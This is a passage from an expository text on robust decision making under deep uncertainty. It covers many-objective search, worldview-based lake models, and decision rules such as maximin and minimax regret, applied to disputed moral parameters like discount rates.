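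An analyst can leave out the weights on different objectives instead of varying them. In *many-objective RDM*, the computer looks for strategies that no other strategy beats on every objective. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem with a deeply uncertain threshold response* sets out the procedure for a lake that pollution could tip into a degraded state. An evolutionary algorithm generates many strategies, keeps the better ones and combines them to produce new ones. The analyst then tests the remaining strategies under other assumptions about the lake, and the parties explore the trade-offs on interactive charts.

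The surviving strategies are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that none can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. This is dominance again, with objectives in place of parameter values. If one strategy dominates another, everyone who gives each objective a positive weight will prefer it, so the parties can drop the dominated strategy without discussing their weights.

The more objectives there are, the fewer strategies the parties can drop because another strategy beats them on every objective. If two strategies' scores were unrelated from one objective to the next, the first would beat the second on both of two objectives a quarter of the time, but on all of 26 objectives only about one time in 67 million (1/2²⁶). A study of the Colorado River's water supply used 26 measures, including reliable deliveries, recreation and cost, during several years of talks among the federal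 government, seven states and other water users. Lempert reports that the task was manageable because many of the measures rose and fell together.

*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example of the many-objective approach. It uses JUSTICE, a climate model from Delft University of Technology, with two objectives, lower global temperature and higher world economic output, where most integrated assessment models maximise a single total. The model covers 57 regions, which the team grouped into 12 agents. Every year from 2015 to 2300, each agent chooses how far to cut emissions and how much of its income to save, and it learns by trial and error which choices bring higher rewards. The team trains the agents under 100 weightings of the two objectives and keeps the policies that no other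 policy beats on both.

The purpose is to show policymakers the trade-offs so that they can discuss them, and the team also uses a standard inequality index, the Gini, to measure how unequally each policy treats the regions. But the set-up contains several value judgements that the unweighted objectives do not reveal:

- World output is a plain sum across the regions, so an extra dollar counts the same in a rich region as in a poor one. In effect, inequality aversion between regions is zero while the agents learn. The Gini index only measures inequality in the results.
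- The temperature reward is 1 divided by the warming in degrees. Reducing warming from 2°C to 1.5°C therefore earns twice as much as reducing it from 4°C to 3°C.
- The agents maximise discounted rewards, so every policy the model finds depends on a chosen discount factor.

All 12 agents also receive the same reward, based on global results, so they behave like a team rather than like countries with rival interests. Biswas and colleagues note that users can easily switch to individual rewards.

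Training on weighted sums can also miss a good compromise. Suppose one policy scores 10 on climate and 0 on output, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. Neither of the first two beats the third on both objectives. But if the weights add up to 1, the third policy's weighted sum is always 4, and at least one of the others always scores 5 or more. An analyst looking for compromises therefore needs a search method that doesn't rely only on weighted sums.

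### Values as separate worldviews

RAND's 2003 study of long-term policy was an early step towards analysing each moral position separately. It compared policies for sustainable development on an index that combined income, length of life and environmental quality. Each of the index's four versions gave environmental quality either no weight or the same weight as each of the other two components, and covered either the whole world or only the rich countries of the OECD. The team then looked for a robust strategy under each version.

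The version that included both the environment and the whole world was the hardest to satisfy. Lempert reports that the adaptive strategy that was most robust on that version was also robust on the other three. The parties could therefore accept one strategy without agreeing on an index. No version gave the environment more weight than income, though, so the result doesn't extend to people who would weight the environment more heavily.

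*Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) went further by letting each party have its own account of the facts as well as its own goals. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) defines a worldview as a linked set of values, beliefs and policy preferences that shapes how a person understands the world and acts in it. The 2020 study took three worldviews from the cultural theory of risk, which is associated with the anthropologist Mary Douglas. *World Views*, a short summary of the theory, contrasts them as follows.

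| Worldview | Nature | Style of management | Main value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | Tolerant within limits | Control | Stability |
| Egalitarian | Fragile | Prevention | Equity and equality |
| Individualist | Robust | Adaptation | Growth |

### The lake model

The study's example is an imaginary town on the shore of a clean lake. New development would benefit some current and future residents, harm others and pollute the water. Nobody knows how much pollution would tip the lake into a degraded state, how dirty the development would be or how well each policy would work.

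The town can regulate pollution and train people for new jobs. Hierarchists and individualists want regulation that responds to conditions, which the model represents as

regulation = b × (pollution − target) + c × warning

Here "warning" is a signal that pollution is nearing the tipping point. The town chooses the target and the strengths of the two responses, b and c. Another number sets how much job training it provides at a given level of unemployment. Egalitarians instead want a fixed level of regulation, because they doubt that anyone can manage a fragile lake by reacting to it.

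Each worldview has its own assumptions about the lake and the economy, its own form of regulation and its own goals. The goals come from a list of eight outcomes:

- the share of the time that the lake is healthy
- the highest level of pollution
- total economic output
- employment in the traditional part of the economy
- unemployment in the traditional part
- unemployment in the new part
- the gap in employment between the two parts
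- the gap in income between them

For each worldview, the analysts set strict limits on some of these outcomes, maximise or minimise others, and leave the rest out of the search.

A many-objective search then finds the Pareto-optimal strategies for each worldview separately. In the original study, total output under these strategies ranged from about 350 to 530 in the model's units. The hierarchist strategies responded more strongly to the warning signal than to pollution above the target, and several egalitarian strategies survived. Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte, who later repeated the searches, report these details in *Value personas based quantitative decision support* (2023).

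Lempert and Turner next asked how each group's strategy would perform if another group were right about the world and judged the results by its own goals. They recorded the answers in a *utopia–dystopia matrix*, with a row for each strategy and a column for each worldview. Using a strategy in the world it was designed for produces a utopia, while using it in another group's world can produce a dystopia. They scored each cell by regret, measured as the straight-line distance between the strategy's outcomes and the nearest Pareto-optimal outcomes for the other worldview.

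Calculating this distance brings back some of the weighting that separate objectives had avoided, because the analyst has to put output, pollution and jobs on a common scale. Doubling the scale for pollution would give it more weight and could change which strategy looks like the best compromise.

Lempert and Turner reached the compromise by redesigning the form of regulation. Their rule keeps regulation constant until pollution per unit of economic activity falls below a threshold. They meant this to be more acceptable to egalitarians, who would get fixed protection while development was still dirty. They then searched for versions of the rule that did well under several worldviews at once, aiming for a strategy that each group could support for its own reasons.

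The study demonstrates a technique using a town and three sets of group preferences that the analysts constructed. No actual egalitarian agreed to the new rule. The strategies may also depend on details of the search. When Schönwandt and colleagues ran the three worldviews with the same parameters but different software, only one egalitarian strategy remained and the hierarchist pattern was reversed. Their tests suggested that a search needs at least 20,000 iterations, and in some cases about 80,000, but they had only enough computing power for 10,000. The difference may therefore come from an unfinished search, and it does not show which set of strategies is right.

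### Testing the idea in an Italian town

Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, compared the lake study with a real dispute she had worked on, a three-year process in a small Italian town that needed protection from landslides. Her team interviewed 43 people and grouped their views into three stories about the problem. In the first, people had overbuilt on the mountain, and the solution was to restore nature with parks, trails and organic gardens. In the second, the cause was heavier rain, and the solution was to build concrete barriers and holding ponds. In the third, money was the main constraint, and a cost-benefit analysis might favour moving the few homes at greatest risk.

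The participants chose the story closest to their own view and rewrote it until it matched. Each group then worked with engineers to design the protection it preferred. After that, the groups negotiated a compromise that combined several measures.

Linnerooth-Bayer supports Lempert and Turner's approach because it does not ask people to give up their worldview. In her experience, participants who change their minds during a meeting usually change them back when they return to their colleagues and political allies. A compromise lasts longer if people can defend it to those allies in their own terms. She thinks the utopia–dystopia matrix could have helped the groups in Italy during the final negotiation.

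The Italian case supports the part of the method in which each group designs its own solution. It is weaker evidence for the modelling, which the town did not use to reach its compromise. Linnerooth-Bayer herself asks whether such sophisticated tools might exclude people, and notes that decision models have a mixed record in negotiations. She adds that many people hold a mixture of the three views.

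In *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, Paul Stern (2021; not the Stern of the climate review) objects to starting with worldviews taken from a theory. He would first ask the people involved what concerns them, then build a model around those concerns. He expects this to produce more competent and legitimate deliberation, and he warns that the extra complexity of Lempert and Turner's method could make it less accessible and less trusted. The Italian process partly followed his advice. The researchers started with interviews. The stories roughly matched the theory, but the participants could rewrite them.

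### Replacing worldviews with value personas

Schönwandt and colleagues instead objected that three worldviews are too few and too coarse. They replaced them with 49 *value personas*, each defined by the importance (low, medium or high) of four values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work: wealth and resources, novelty, obedience to rules, and care for nature. Wealth and nature are opposites in this scheme, so they cannot both be low or both be high, which leaves seven of the nine possible pairs. The same applies to novelty and rules, giving 7 × 7 = 49 personas.

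The team scored, from 0 to 5, how strongly each value relates to each of the eight outcomes in the lake model. These scores determine which outcomes a persona treats as limits, which as targets and which it ignores. An analyst can then change one value slightly and see how the preferred strategy responds, which is impossible with three fixed worldviews. The finer scale doesn't make the personas more realistic, however, because the team chose the scores itself, calibrated them against the three worldviews, and adjusted some to make the personas' goals more varied.

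In Schönwandt and colleagues' experiment, every persona that wanted fixed regulation had a poor economy, and none that wanted fully adaptive regulation did. The experiment can't show whether fixed regulation caused this, because the personas that care most about nature also tend to get a lake with a low critical level of pollution, which restricts the economy whatever form the regulation takes. Schönwandt and colleagues recognise this overlap.

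The same objection applies to Lempert and Turner's worldviews. How much pollution a lake can absorb does not depend on how much anyone cares about nature. Lempert combines beliefs with values because disagreements about values often turn into disagreements about facts, as research by the legal scholar Dan Kahan on public views of climate science suggests. Combining them may describe the parties accurately, but it hides which part of the dispute evidence could settle.

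An analyst can keep each group's worldview in the analysis and still separate goals from factual assumptions by running each group's goals with every group's assumptions. With three groups, this takes nine sets of runs. The town should study the lake if the best strategy changes with the factual assumptions but not with the goals, but more research on the lake will not end the dispute if the best strategy changes with the goals even when everyone uses the same assumptions.

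### What redesign can and cannot settle

RDM's main advantage over a simple test of the range is that it can produce better options. In the earlier flood example, the sea wall was worth 90, 40 and 15 units at discount rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, while the pumps were worth 50, 38 and 30. Suppose engineers propose installing pumps and reserving land for a wall, which the council would build only if the sea rose past a set level. If this plan is worth 88, 42 and 31 units, it beats the pumps at every rate and the wall at two of the three. People who favour a rate of 1% would lose only 2 units by accepting the plan instead of the wall, compared with 40 if they accepted the pumps.

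This works when a new option can give each party most of what it wants. It fails when the parties want incompatible things, for example if one group in the lake town rejects all development and another rejects any limit on it. More computing can show that no available strategy satisfies both groups, but the town still has to choose one.

Someone also has to define failure. The water agency set its limit at a 20% cost overrun. With a limit of 10%, at least as many futures would have counted as failures, and different conditions might have explained them. A plan could also stay within a limit on total cost while raising bills beyond what poor households can afford. Choosing measures and worldviews involves similar judgements, so part of the dispute can shift from the numbers to how the analysis is set up. Parties can reduce this risk by setting their own limits, as the Italian groups wrote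 their own stories, and by seeing the results for each limit separately.

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, claims that such methods can repair broken conversations among experts, decision makers and the public. The experimental evidence he described in 2014 is more modest. In one experiment, people preferred seeing results across the whole range of plausible probabilities to seeing a single ranking. In another study, participants generally understood the results of scenario discovery, though some experts found them harder to follow than ordinary scenarios. Neither study tested whether the methods made people with opposing values more likely to agree on a decision.

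The method also suits some institutions better than others. A water agency that negotiates with its users has the discretion to explore several views. Lempert acknowledges that a regulator acting under powers delegated by elected politicians may need to limit its own discretion, and its rules may favour a single ranking. If one strategy passes under every view, the regulator can report that. Otherwise, he suggests that it publish the conditions under which it would have decided differently. A regulator using a social cost of carbon, for example, could compare the regret of setting the figure too high with the regret of setting it too low.

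## Choosing when no option wins across the whole range

Sometimes no redesign gives every party most of what it wants, or the decision is due before anyone can attempt one. A council or charity with a split verdict must still choose. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices. They proposed them mostly for uncertainty about facts, where each column of a table is a way the world might turn out. The rules also work when each column is a value of a moral parameter, but most of them then need an assumption about how to compare scores across moral views.

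Suppose three options have these scores at three values of a moral parameter, and higher is better.

| Option | First value | Second value | Third value | Worst score | Largest regret | Values with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

None of the three dominates another, so the parties can't discard any of them on that ground.

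*Maximin* means choosing the option with the highest worst score. A can score as low as 0 and C as low as 3, but B never scores below 4, so the choice is B.

*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best available score, is smallest. The best scores available at the three values are 12, 7 and 4. A matches the best score at the first two values but falls 4 short at the third, and B falls 8 short at the first. C falls short by 3, 2 and 1, so the choice is C because its largest regret is only 3.

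*Satisficing* means setting a minimum acceptable score and choosing the option that reaches it at the most parameter values. With a minimum of 6, A reaches it at two values, C at one and B at none, so the choice is A. With a minimum of 4, B reaches it at all three values and the others at only two, so the choice is B.

### Rules that only narrow the list

*Admissibility rules* exclude some options and leave the choice among the rest to another rule. The weaker version admits every undominated option, which here means all three. The stricter version admits only options that are best for at least one parameter value, so it excludes C, the option that minimax regret selects.

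The case for excluding C is that, if one of the three values is correct, C is certain not to be the best option. But the loss from choosing C is never more than 3, and someone who doesn't know which value is correct may reasonably accept a certain small loss to avoid a possible large one. The exclusion can also depend on which values the analyst happened to list. If the scores change steadily between the second value and the third, C is the best option from 40% to 50% of the way along, so a finer list of values would have kept it in.

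*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) criticises both versions for the opposite fault, that they admit too many options. An option can qualify because of a single favourable estimate, however badly it does on all the others. Here, B qualifies only because of the third value. The paper deals with rival probability estimates and sets aside disagreement about values, but this objection applies equally to a range of moral parameters.

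They also object that maximin gives the most pessimistic estimate too much influence. In the table, C scores 1 point lower than B at the third value and 5 points higher at the first. Maximin would still choose B if C's advantage at the first value were 5,000 points. A related rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst scores. It chooses B if the weight on the best score is below 1/6, C if it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and A if it is above 1/2. The parties would have to agree on that weight, and the rule still leaves out every score between the best and worst.

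### Splitting the budget

If the options are programmes that can share a budget, a mixture may do better than any of them alone. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, describes a planner who must treat a population without knowing which of two treatments is better. The planner minimises maximum regret by giving one treatment to a certain share of people and the other to the rest.

The same approach works for the programmes in the table if each one's results are proportional to its funding. Spending a third of the budget on A and two thirds on C would score 10, about 5.7 and 2. The largest regret would be 2, compared with 3 for C alone.

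A mixture can be morally objectionable because it treats identical people differently. Manski points out that even if everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, they end up treated unequally. Democracies usually insist on equal treatment in the outcome, so people with the same income and deductions owe the same tax, but they accept random selection for jury service and tax audits. Some decisions, such as whether to build a sea wall, also can't be split.

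### Comparing scores across moral views

Each rule uses different information from the table.

| Rule | Comparison it needs between moral views |
|---|---|
| Admissibility | None |
| Satisficing, with a separate threshold for each view | Only how many votes each view gets |
| Maximin | Whether a score on one view is higher or lower than a score on another |
| Minimax regret | Whether a loss on one view is larger or smaller than a loss on another |

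Adding 10 to every score in the third column doesn't change how much better one option is than another on that view, so the regrets stay the same and minimax regret still selects C. But A's worst score is now 7, B's is 4 and C's is 5, so maximin now selects A instead of B.

If we double every score in the first column of the original table, maximin still favours B. But minimax regret switches from C to A, because C's largest regret rises from 3 to 6 while A's stays at 4. Someone who uses minimax regret must therefore be able to say that one point on the first view matters as much as one point on the third.

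Economists have the same problem when they compare different people's welfare. As Manski explains, John Rawls proposed judging a society by its worst-off members, which requires only an ordering of who is better or worse off. This rule ignores how people above the minimum fare. John Harsanyi proposed adding up everyone's welfare, which requires a common unit and doesn't protect against extreme inequality.

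A common unit is easier to find for some parameters than for others. For discount rates, the analyst can measure every loss in today's money. For species weights, the choice of unit can decide the result. Suppose one programme produces 10 units of human welfare and another produces 1,000 units of hen welfare, and the parties defend weights of 0.001 and 0.1 for hen welfare relative to human welfare. In human units, the largest possible loss is 9 from choosing the hen programme and 90 from choosing the human programme, so an analyst who minimises the largest loss would choose the hen programme. In hen units, those losses are 9,000 and 900, so the same analyst would choose the human programme.

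| Weight of a hen | Human programme, in human units | Hen programme, in human units | Human programme, in hen units | Hen programme, in hen units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

In human units, the largest regret is 90 for the human programme and 9 for the hen programme, so minimax regret favours the hen programme. In hen units, the largest regret is 900 for the human programme and 9,000 for the hen programme, so minimax regret favours the human programme. The facts and the two moral views are the same in both cases, so an analyst who reports only one result has settled the dispute by choosing a unit. If the parties can't agree on a unit, the analyst should not use minimax regret as the deciding rule.

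### How an unchosen option can change the choice

Under minimax regret, removing an option nobody was going to choose can also change the result. In the original table, B has the best score at the third value. Without B, C's 3 is the best score there, so A's largest regret drops from 4 to 3 and A ties with C. If A had scored 12.5 at the first value instead of 12, removing B would have changed the choice from C to A.

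Adding an option can do the same. Suppose someone proposes option D, which scores 16, 0 and 0. Nobody using minimax regret would choose D, because its largest regret is 7. But D raises the best score at the first value to 16, which raises C's largest regret to 7 and leaves A's at 4. A supporter of A could therefore get A chosen by proposing D.

People who use regret can reply that a choice should depend on what else was possible, because regret measures what the chooser gave up. RAND's developers favour regret partly because decision makers want strategies that won't look foolish later beside the alternatives. This concern is sensible, but using regret lets whoever controls the list of options influence the outcome. The parties can limit this influence by agreeing on the list before anyone calculates scores, and by including only options that the decision maker could carry out. The analyst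 can then remove each unchosen option in turn to see whether the choice changes.

Maximin and satisficing with a fixed threshold avoid the problem, because an option's worst score and the number of parameter values at which it scores at least 6 don't depend on the other options.

### The case for and against robust satisficing

Satisficing over a range of values, or *robust satisficing*, also has defenders outside RAND. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose it in *What Makes A Good Decision?* as a standard of rational choice when trying to maximise utility may be self-deceptive.

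It isn't obvious why an option should be judged by whether it is "good enough" rather than by whether it is best at the most values, the rule that the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s for sets of probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to voting. Starr's rule resembles an election in which each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles *approval voting*, in which each voter names every acceptable candidate.

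When voters can name only one favourite, similar options can split the vote. In one example, 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone, so the combination wins. If the ballot lists two versions of the combination, one with a larger subsidy and one with a smaller, its supporters may divide 30% to 30%, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most people who accept one version would also accept the other, so listing both would not help the tax alone. This matters in policy analysis because an analyst can divide almost any policy into several versions.

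The argument works only if the threshold is fixed. RDM analysts usually define a satisfactory result as one with low regret, so the standard changes with the list of options. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend an absolute threshold instead. They add that avoiding catastrophe calls for an absolute threshold, because a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

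Mogensen and Thorstad's main worry about robust satisficing is that it may bring back the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. Saying that an option succeeds in "more" of the possible futures requires some measure of how much each future counts. If the analyst counts them all equally, and exactly one of them will happen, this looks much like giving them equal probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply for cases where the analyst weights probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence supports the whole set of estimates and no single estimate is correct, then the weight on an estimate isn't the probability that it is true. They are unsure how many people this will persuade.

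For moral parameters, the number of grid points at which an option passes can be read as the analyst's degree of belief or as the parties' votes, but it measures neither well because it depends on which values are on the grid. Suppose a project is good enough at every discount rate up to 3%. It passes at three of the seven whole-number rates from 1% to 7%, but at five of seven if the grid is 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 5% and 7%.

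Robust satisficing also ignores how far an option misses the threshold. With a threshold of 6, A wins in the original table although it scores 0 at the third value, and it would still win if it scored −1,000 there. A party that holds the third value might reasonably reject that result. One remedy is to add a floor below which no option may score at any value, but the parties would then have to agree on the floor as well.

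Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that other voting methods might be better than approval voting, and call this the strongest obstacle to their defence. The method they defend also lacks a track record, because it is recent and its users apply it to decisions whose effects will take decades or centuries to appear. The case for it therefore rests mainly on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable. When several options pass equally often, a satisficer should at least discard any that another option dominates.

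### Minimax regret over seven discount rates

DeCanio and colleagues carried out the most direct test of minimax regret on a disputed moral parameter, using six climate models and whole-number discount rates from 1% to 7%. They had first applied the rule to the models alone in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021), where they contrasted it with worst-case planning, which would set policy by whichever model projects the most warming.

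The study reduced each climate model to a single number, the warming caused by a given amount of cumulative carbon emissions. This ranges from about 1.6°C per trillion tonnes of carbon in the least sensitive model, GFDL, to about 2.4°C in the most sensitive, MIROC. For each of the 42 pairs of a climate model and a discount rate, the study calculated the path of emissions cuts that minimises the discounted cost of the cuts plus the damage from warming. Adding a policy of no cuts made 43 policies, and the study calculated the regret of each one under every pair.

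They repeated the exercise for each combination of three levels of abatement cost and three levels of climate damage. In all nine settings, the policy with the smallest maximum regret was designed for a discount rate of 2%. The climate model behind it varied, but was always one of the three most sensitive. In seven of the nine settings, the chosen policy kept peak warming below 2°C even if MIROC was right.

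DeCanio and colleagues argue that people with incompatible values could accept a minimax-regret policy. Each person can use the discount rate and model they believe in to see how far the policy falls short of the one they would have chosen. Minimax regret makes the largest of these shortfalls as small as possible. They compare this to Rawls's concern for the worst off, though Rawls applied maximin to people's circumstances and they apply minimax regret to people's opinions about policy. They concede that where disagreement is sharp, it may be more realistic to treat policy making as a political contest than as the work of a planner.

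The argument has some force. In the middle setting, the chosen policy is the best path for a 2% rate and the French climate model IPSL. Its largest regret is 0.273, for someone who believes in a 1% rate and the MIROC model and so wants faster cuts. Someone who believes in a 4% rate and the GFDL model, and so wants slower cuts, has almost the same regret, 0.270. Doing nothing has a maximum regret of 44.2.

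Whether the complaints really are equal depends on the unit. The losses that DeCanio and colleagues report imply that these regrets are percentage points of the discounted value of all future world output. For example, at a 1% rate in the British model HadGEM2, doing nothing costs 42.02% of that total and the best path costs 3.51%. The difference matches the regret of 38.51 in their table. But the total depends on the discount rate. If world output stayed constant, its discounted value would be 100 years' worth of output at 1% and only about 14 years' worth at 7%.

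Minimax regret also does not depend on how many people hold a view. A rate of 1% affects the choice equally whether half the population defends it or one person does.

### Recalculating the result with a different range

The nine settings varied the costs and damages but always used the same range of discount rates. DeCanio and colleagues published every regret for the middle setting, so anyone can repeat the choice with a different range. The first row below is their result, and the others are recalculations that do not appear in their paper. Each recalculation leaves out some discount rates, both as views that people might hold and as the basis for policies.

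| Rates included | Policy with the smallest maximum regret | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 7% | 2%, IPSL | 0.273 |
| 1% to 4% | 2%, IPSL | 0.273 |
| 2% to 7% | 3%, HadGEM2 | 0.133 |
| 3% to 7% | 4%, HadGEM2 | 0.072 |

Leaving out the three highest rates does not change the choice of 2%. Leaving out only the lowest rate moves the choice to 3%, and leaving out the two lowest moves it to 4%, though a 3% policy then does almost as well, with a maximum regret of 0.074. The lower bound of the range therefore largely determines the chosen rate.

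The low end of the range determines the choice because mistakes in one direction cause much more regret than mistakes in the other. If HadGEM2 is right, following the best path for 7% when the correct rate is 1% produces a regret of 4.73, while following the best path for 1% when the correct rate is 7% produces a regret of only 0.28. Someone who discounts at 7% gives costs and benefits 50 years from now about 3% of the weight of those today, so they object to an overambitious policy mainly for its extra spending in the first few decades. Someone who discounts at 1% gives costs and benefits 50 years from now about 60% of today's weight, and those 200 years from now about 14%, so for them a policy that cuts too little brings centuries of damage that still counts heavily.

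The size of that damage also depends on a pessimistic baseline. Without cuts, emissions in the model keep growing through this century and stay high until about 2150, and under HadGEM2 the world eventually warms by 14.7°C. DeCanio and colleagues describe the appropriate baseline as highly uncertain. A milder one would probably reduce the regrets at a 1% discount rate more than those at 7%, because most of the difference in damage would come late.

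Measuring regret in output instead of percentage points also changes which policy is chosen, and both units are defensible. Multiplying each regret by the discounted value of a constant world output converts the percentage points into amounts of output. On this calculation, which is also not in the paper, the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the full range is one designed for 1%.

DeCanio and colleagues present their finding as a new reason to use a rate of about 2% in climate policy. It shows only that, if the parties accept 1% to 7% as the range and shares of discounted output as the unit, a policy designed for 2% has the smallest worst-case regret of the 43 they compared. A path between two of those policies might do better still. They left out a rate of zero, using 1% as an approximation, because their model has an infinite time horizon and no solution at zero. The omission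 matters because at least half of the economists in the 2014 survey gave 1% or less as their lowest acceptable rate. The pattern in the table suggests that a lower bound below 1% would lower the chosen rate further.

### Keeping the status quo

Many institutions follow another, unstated rule of keeping the current policy unless everyone agrees that a change would be better. Under this rule, policy changes only when an alternative dominates the status quo across the range. It doesn't require comparing scores across moral views, and it always gives an answer.

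In the three-option table, none of A, B and C dominates another, so under that answer the town keeps whichever it already has. Two towns with the same options and the same moral disagreement would then follow different policies because of their histories, and that difference needs a justification.

One possible reason to keep the existing policy is that people have made plans around it, and dismantling it takes money and effort. But an analyst can include these burdens in the scores of the alternatives, and if the existing policy still doesn't win throughout the range, the burdens can't justify keeping it. Another reason is that waiting may bring better information. This is often a good argument when the uncertainty is about facts, especially if the change would be hard to undo. It is weaker for a moral parameter, because no experiment will reveal the correct value of ρ, although people may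 change their minds after more discussion.

The best argument for keeping the status quo is that a government should perhaps be able to justify the burdens it imposes in terms that the people who bear them accept, and it can't do this for everyone when the verdict is split. The argument is strongest when the status quo leaves people alone and the change would coerce them. It is much weaker when the status quo harms people, as it does when emissions continue, because those people could equally demand a justification for leaving the policy in place.

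The regrets that DeCanio and colleagues published also show how much can be lost by following this rule. If the status quo is no cuts, several abatement paths do better under all 42 pairs, according to a further calculation from their table, so the rule would allow some action. But all of those paths are mild, with a maximum regret of at least 4.6, about 17 times that of the 2% policy. The rule blocks the 2% policy because someone who believes in 7% and GFDL would have a regret of 0.225 under it and only 0.020 if society did nothing. Following the rule would therefore mean giving up a gain of more than 40 percentage points on one view to avoid a loss of about a fifth of a point on another.

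To avoid accidentally giving the status quo this power, an analyst can list the current policy in the table as an option, with its own score at every value and its own largest regret. If a law or constitution requires broad agreement before any change, the analyst can say so and name the views blocking the change.

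## Replacing the range with one compromise value

All of these rules keep the disputed values separate until the final choice. The main alternative is to merge them at the start into one compromise value and evaluate every option with it. This removes split verdicts, because a single value gives a single ranking. But different ways of merging the values produce very different compromises.

### Averaging discount factors instead of rates

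Suppose the parties give equal weight to discount rates of 1% and 7%. A benefit of 1,000 units in 100 years is worth about 370 today at 1% and about 1 at 7%, an average of about 185. The single rate that gives 185 is about 1.7%. The obvious compromise of 4% gives only about 20.

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued that an evaluator should average the discount factors (the weights on each year), not the rates. The table applies his method to rates of 1% and 7%.

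| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Equivalent constant rate | Rate for the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.034 | 0.321 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% | 1.02% |
| 200 | 0.137 | 0.000001 | 0.068 | 1.4% | 1.00% |

The compromise rate falls over time because compounding shrinks the discount factor for 7% much faster than the factor for 1%. After 100 years, the factor for 1% makes up 99.7% of the average. Weitzman proved that, as the horizon grows, the compromise rate always approaches the lowest rate given any weight.

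When discount factors are averaged, a rate with little support can account for most of the result in the distant future. If the parties give 5% of the weight to a rate of zero and split the rest equally between 1% and 7%, the zero rate accounts for about two thirds of the average discount factor after 300 years.

Weitzman's argument was about uncertainty in future returns on capital. He imagined that a century from now people might have a clean new technology and very fast growth, or crowding, pollution and disappointingly slow progress. Nobody knows which, so he weighted the discount factor in each scenario by that scenario's probability. He also assumed that the project was small and that its payoff did not depend on which scenario occurred. An analyst who applies the method to moral disagreement has to replace the probabilities with weights on people's views and justify those weights in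 some other way.

Weitzman later applied the method to his survey of economists. According to Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, the average answer was 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94%. If the answers follow a gamma distribution, the bell-like but lopsided curve that Weitzman used, the rate t years ahead is

R(t) = μ / (1 + tσ²/μ)

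where μ is the average answer and σ the standard deviation. The rate starts near 4%, falls to about 1.9% after 50 years and reaches about 1.2% after 100. More disagreement among the experts makes it fall faster.

The compromise rate also depends on the year in which the evaluator assumes one unit matters equally under both views. The table uses today. If the evaluator uses year 100 instead, a unit today is worth 2.7 year-100 units at 1% and 868 at 7%. The average is 435, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3% instead of 1.7%.

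Economists call this the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. When returns are uncertain, they have a good solution: weight each scenario by how much extra consumption is worth in it. The two calculations then agree, and the long-run rate still falls towards the lowest rate. Moral disagreement has no equivalent solution, because no fact about consumption shows how much a unit on one view is worth on another. The choice of year has the same effect here as the choice between human and hen units had for minimax regret.

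### Heal and Millner's representative rate

In *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, Heal and Millner (2014) propose a method designed for moral disagreement. They regard ρ as a basic ethical judgement on which reasonable people can disagree, like a view on abortion or the death penalty. They therefore think an economist should represent the spread of views in a society rather than impose one of them.

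They imagine a planner who divides the world's consumption among people with different values of ρ. The planner gives each view a weight equal to the share of people who hold it, and divides consumption efficiently, so that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Patient people get more of their consumption later and impatient people get more of it earlier. The representative rate is the one that describes how the group as a whole values consumption at each date:

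ρ*(t) = Σ sᵢ(t) · ρᵢ

sᵢ(t) = (wᵢe^(−ρᵢt))^(1/η) / Σⱼ (wⱼe^(−ρⱼt))^(1/η)

Here wᵢ is the weight on view i, and sᵢ(t) is the share of consumption that goes to its holders at time t. Heal and Millner gave equal weights to Stern's 0.1% and to 1.5%, a value that Nordhaus adopted after his 3%. The formula then gives these rates:

| Years ahead | ρ* if η = 1 | ρ* if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80% | 0.80% |
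| 50 | 0.56% | 0.68% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 0.56% |
| 200 | 0.18% | 0.38% |
| 400 | 0.11% | 0.18% |

With η = 1, the formula amounts to averaging discount factors. A higher η slows the decline in the discount rate, because people then dislike uneven consumption more, so the planner moves less consumption between dates. In both columns, the rate eventually reaches Stern's 0.1%.

Heal and Millner put the representative rate ρ* into the US government's version of DICE and calculated the social cost of carbon for values of η from 1 to 3. At every value, the compromise cost lay between the cost with Stern's ρ and the cost with Nordhaus's, because ρ* always lies between their two rates. The dollar gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's costs was smaller when η was high, but even at η = 3 Stern's ρ gave a cost 74% higher than Nordhaus's.

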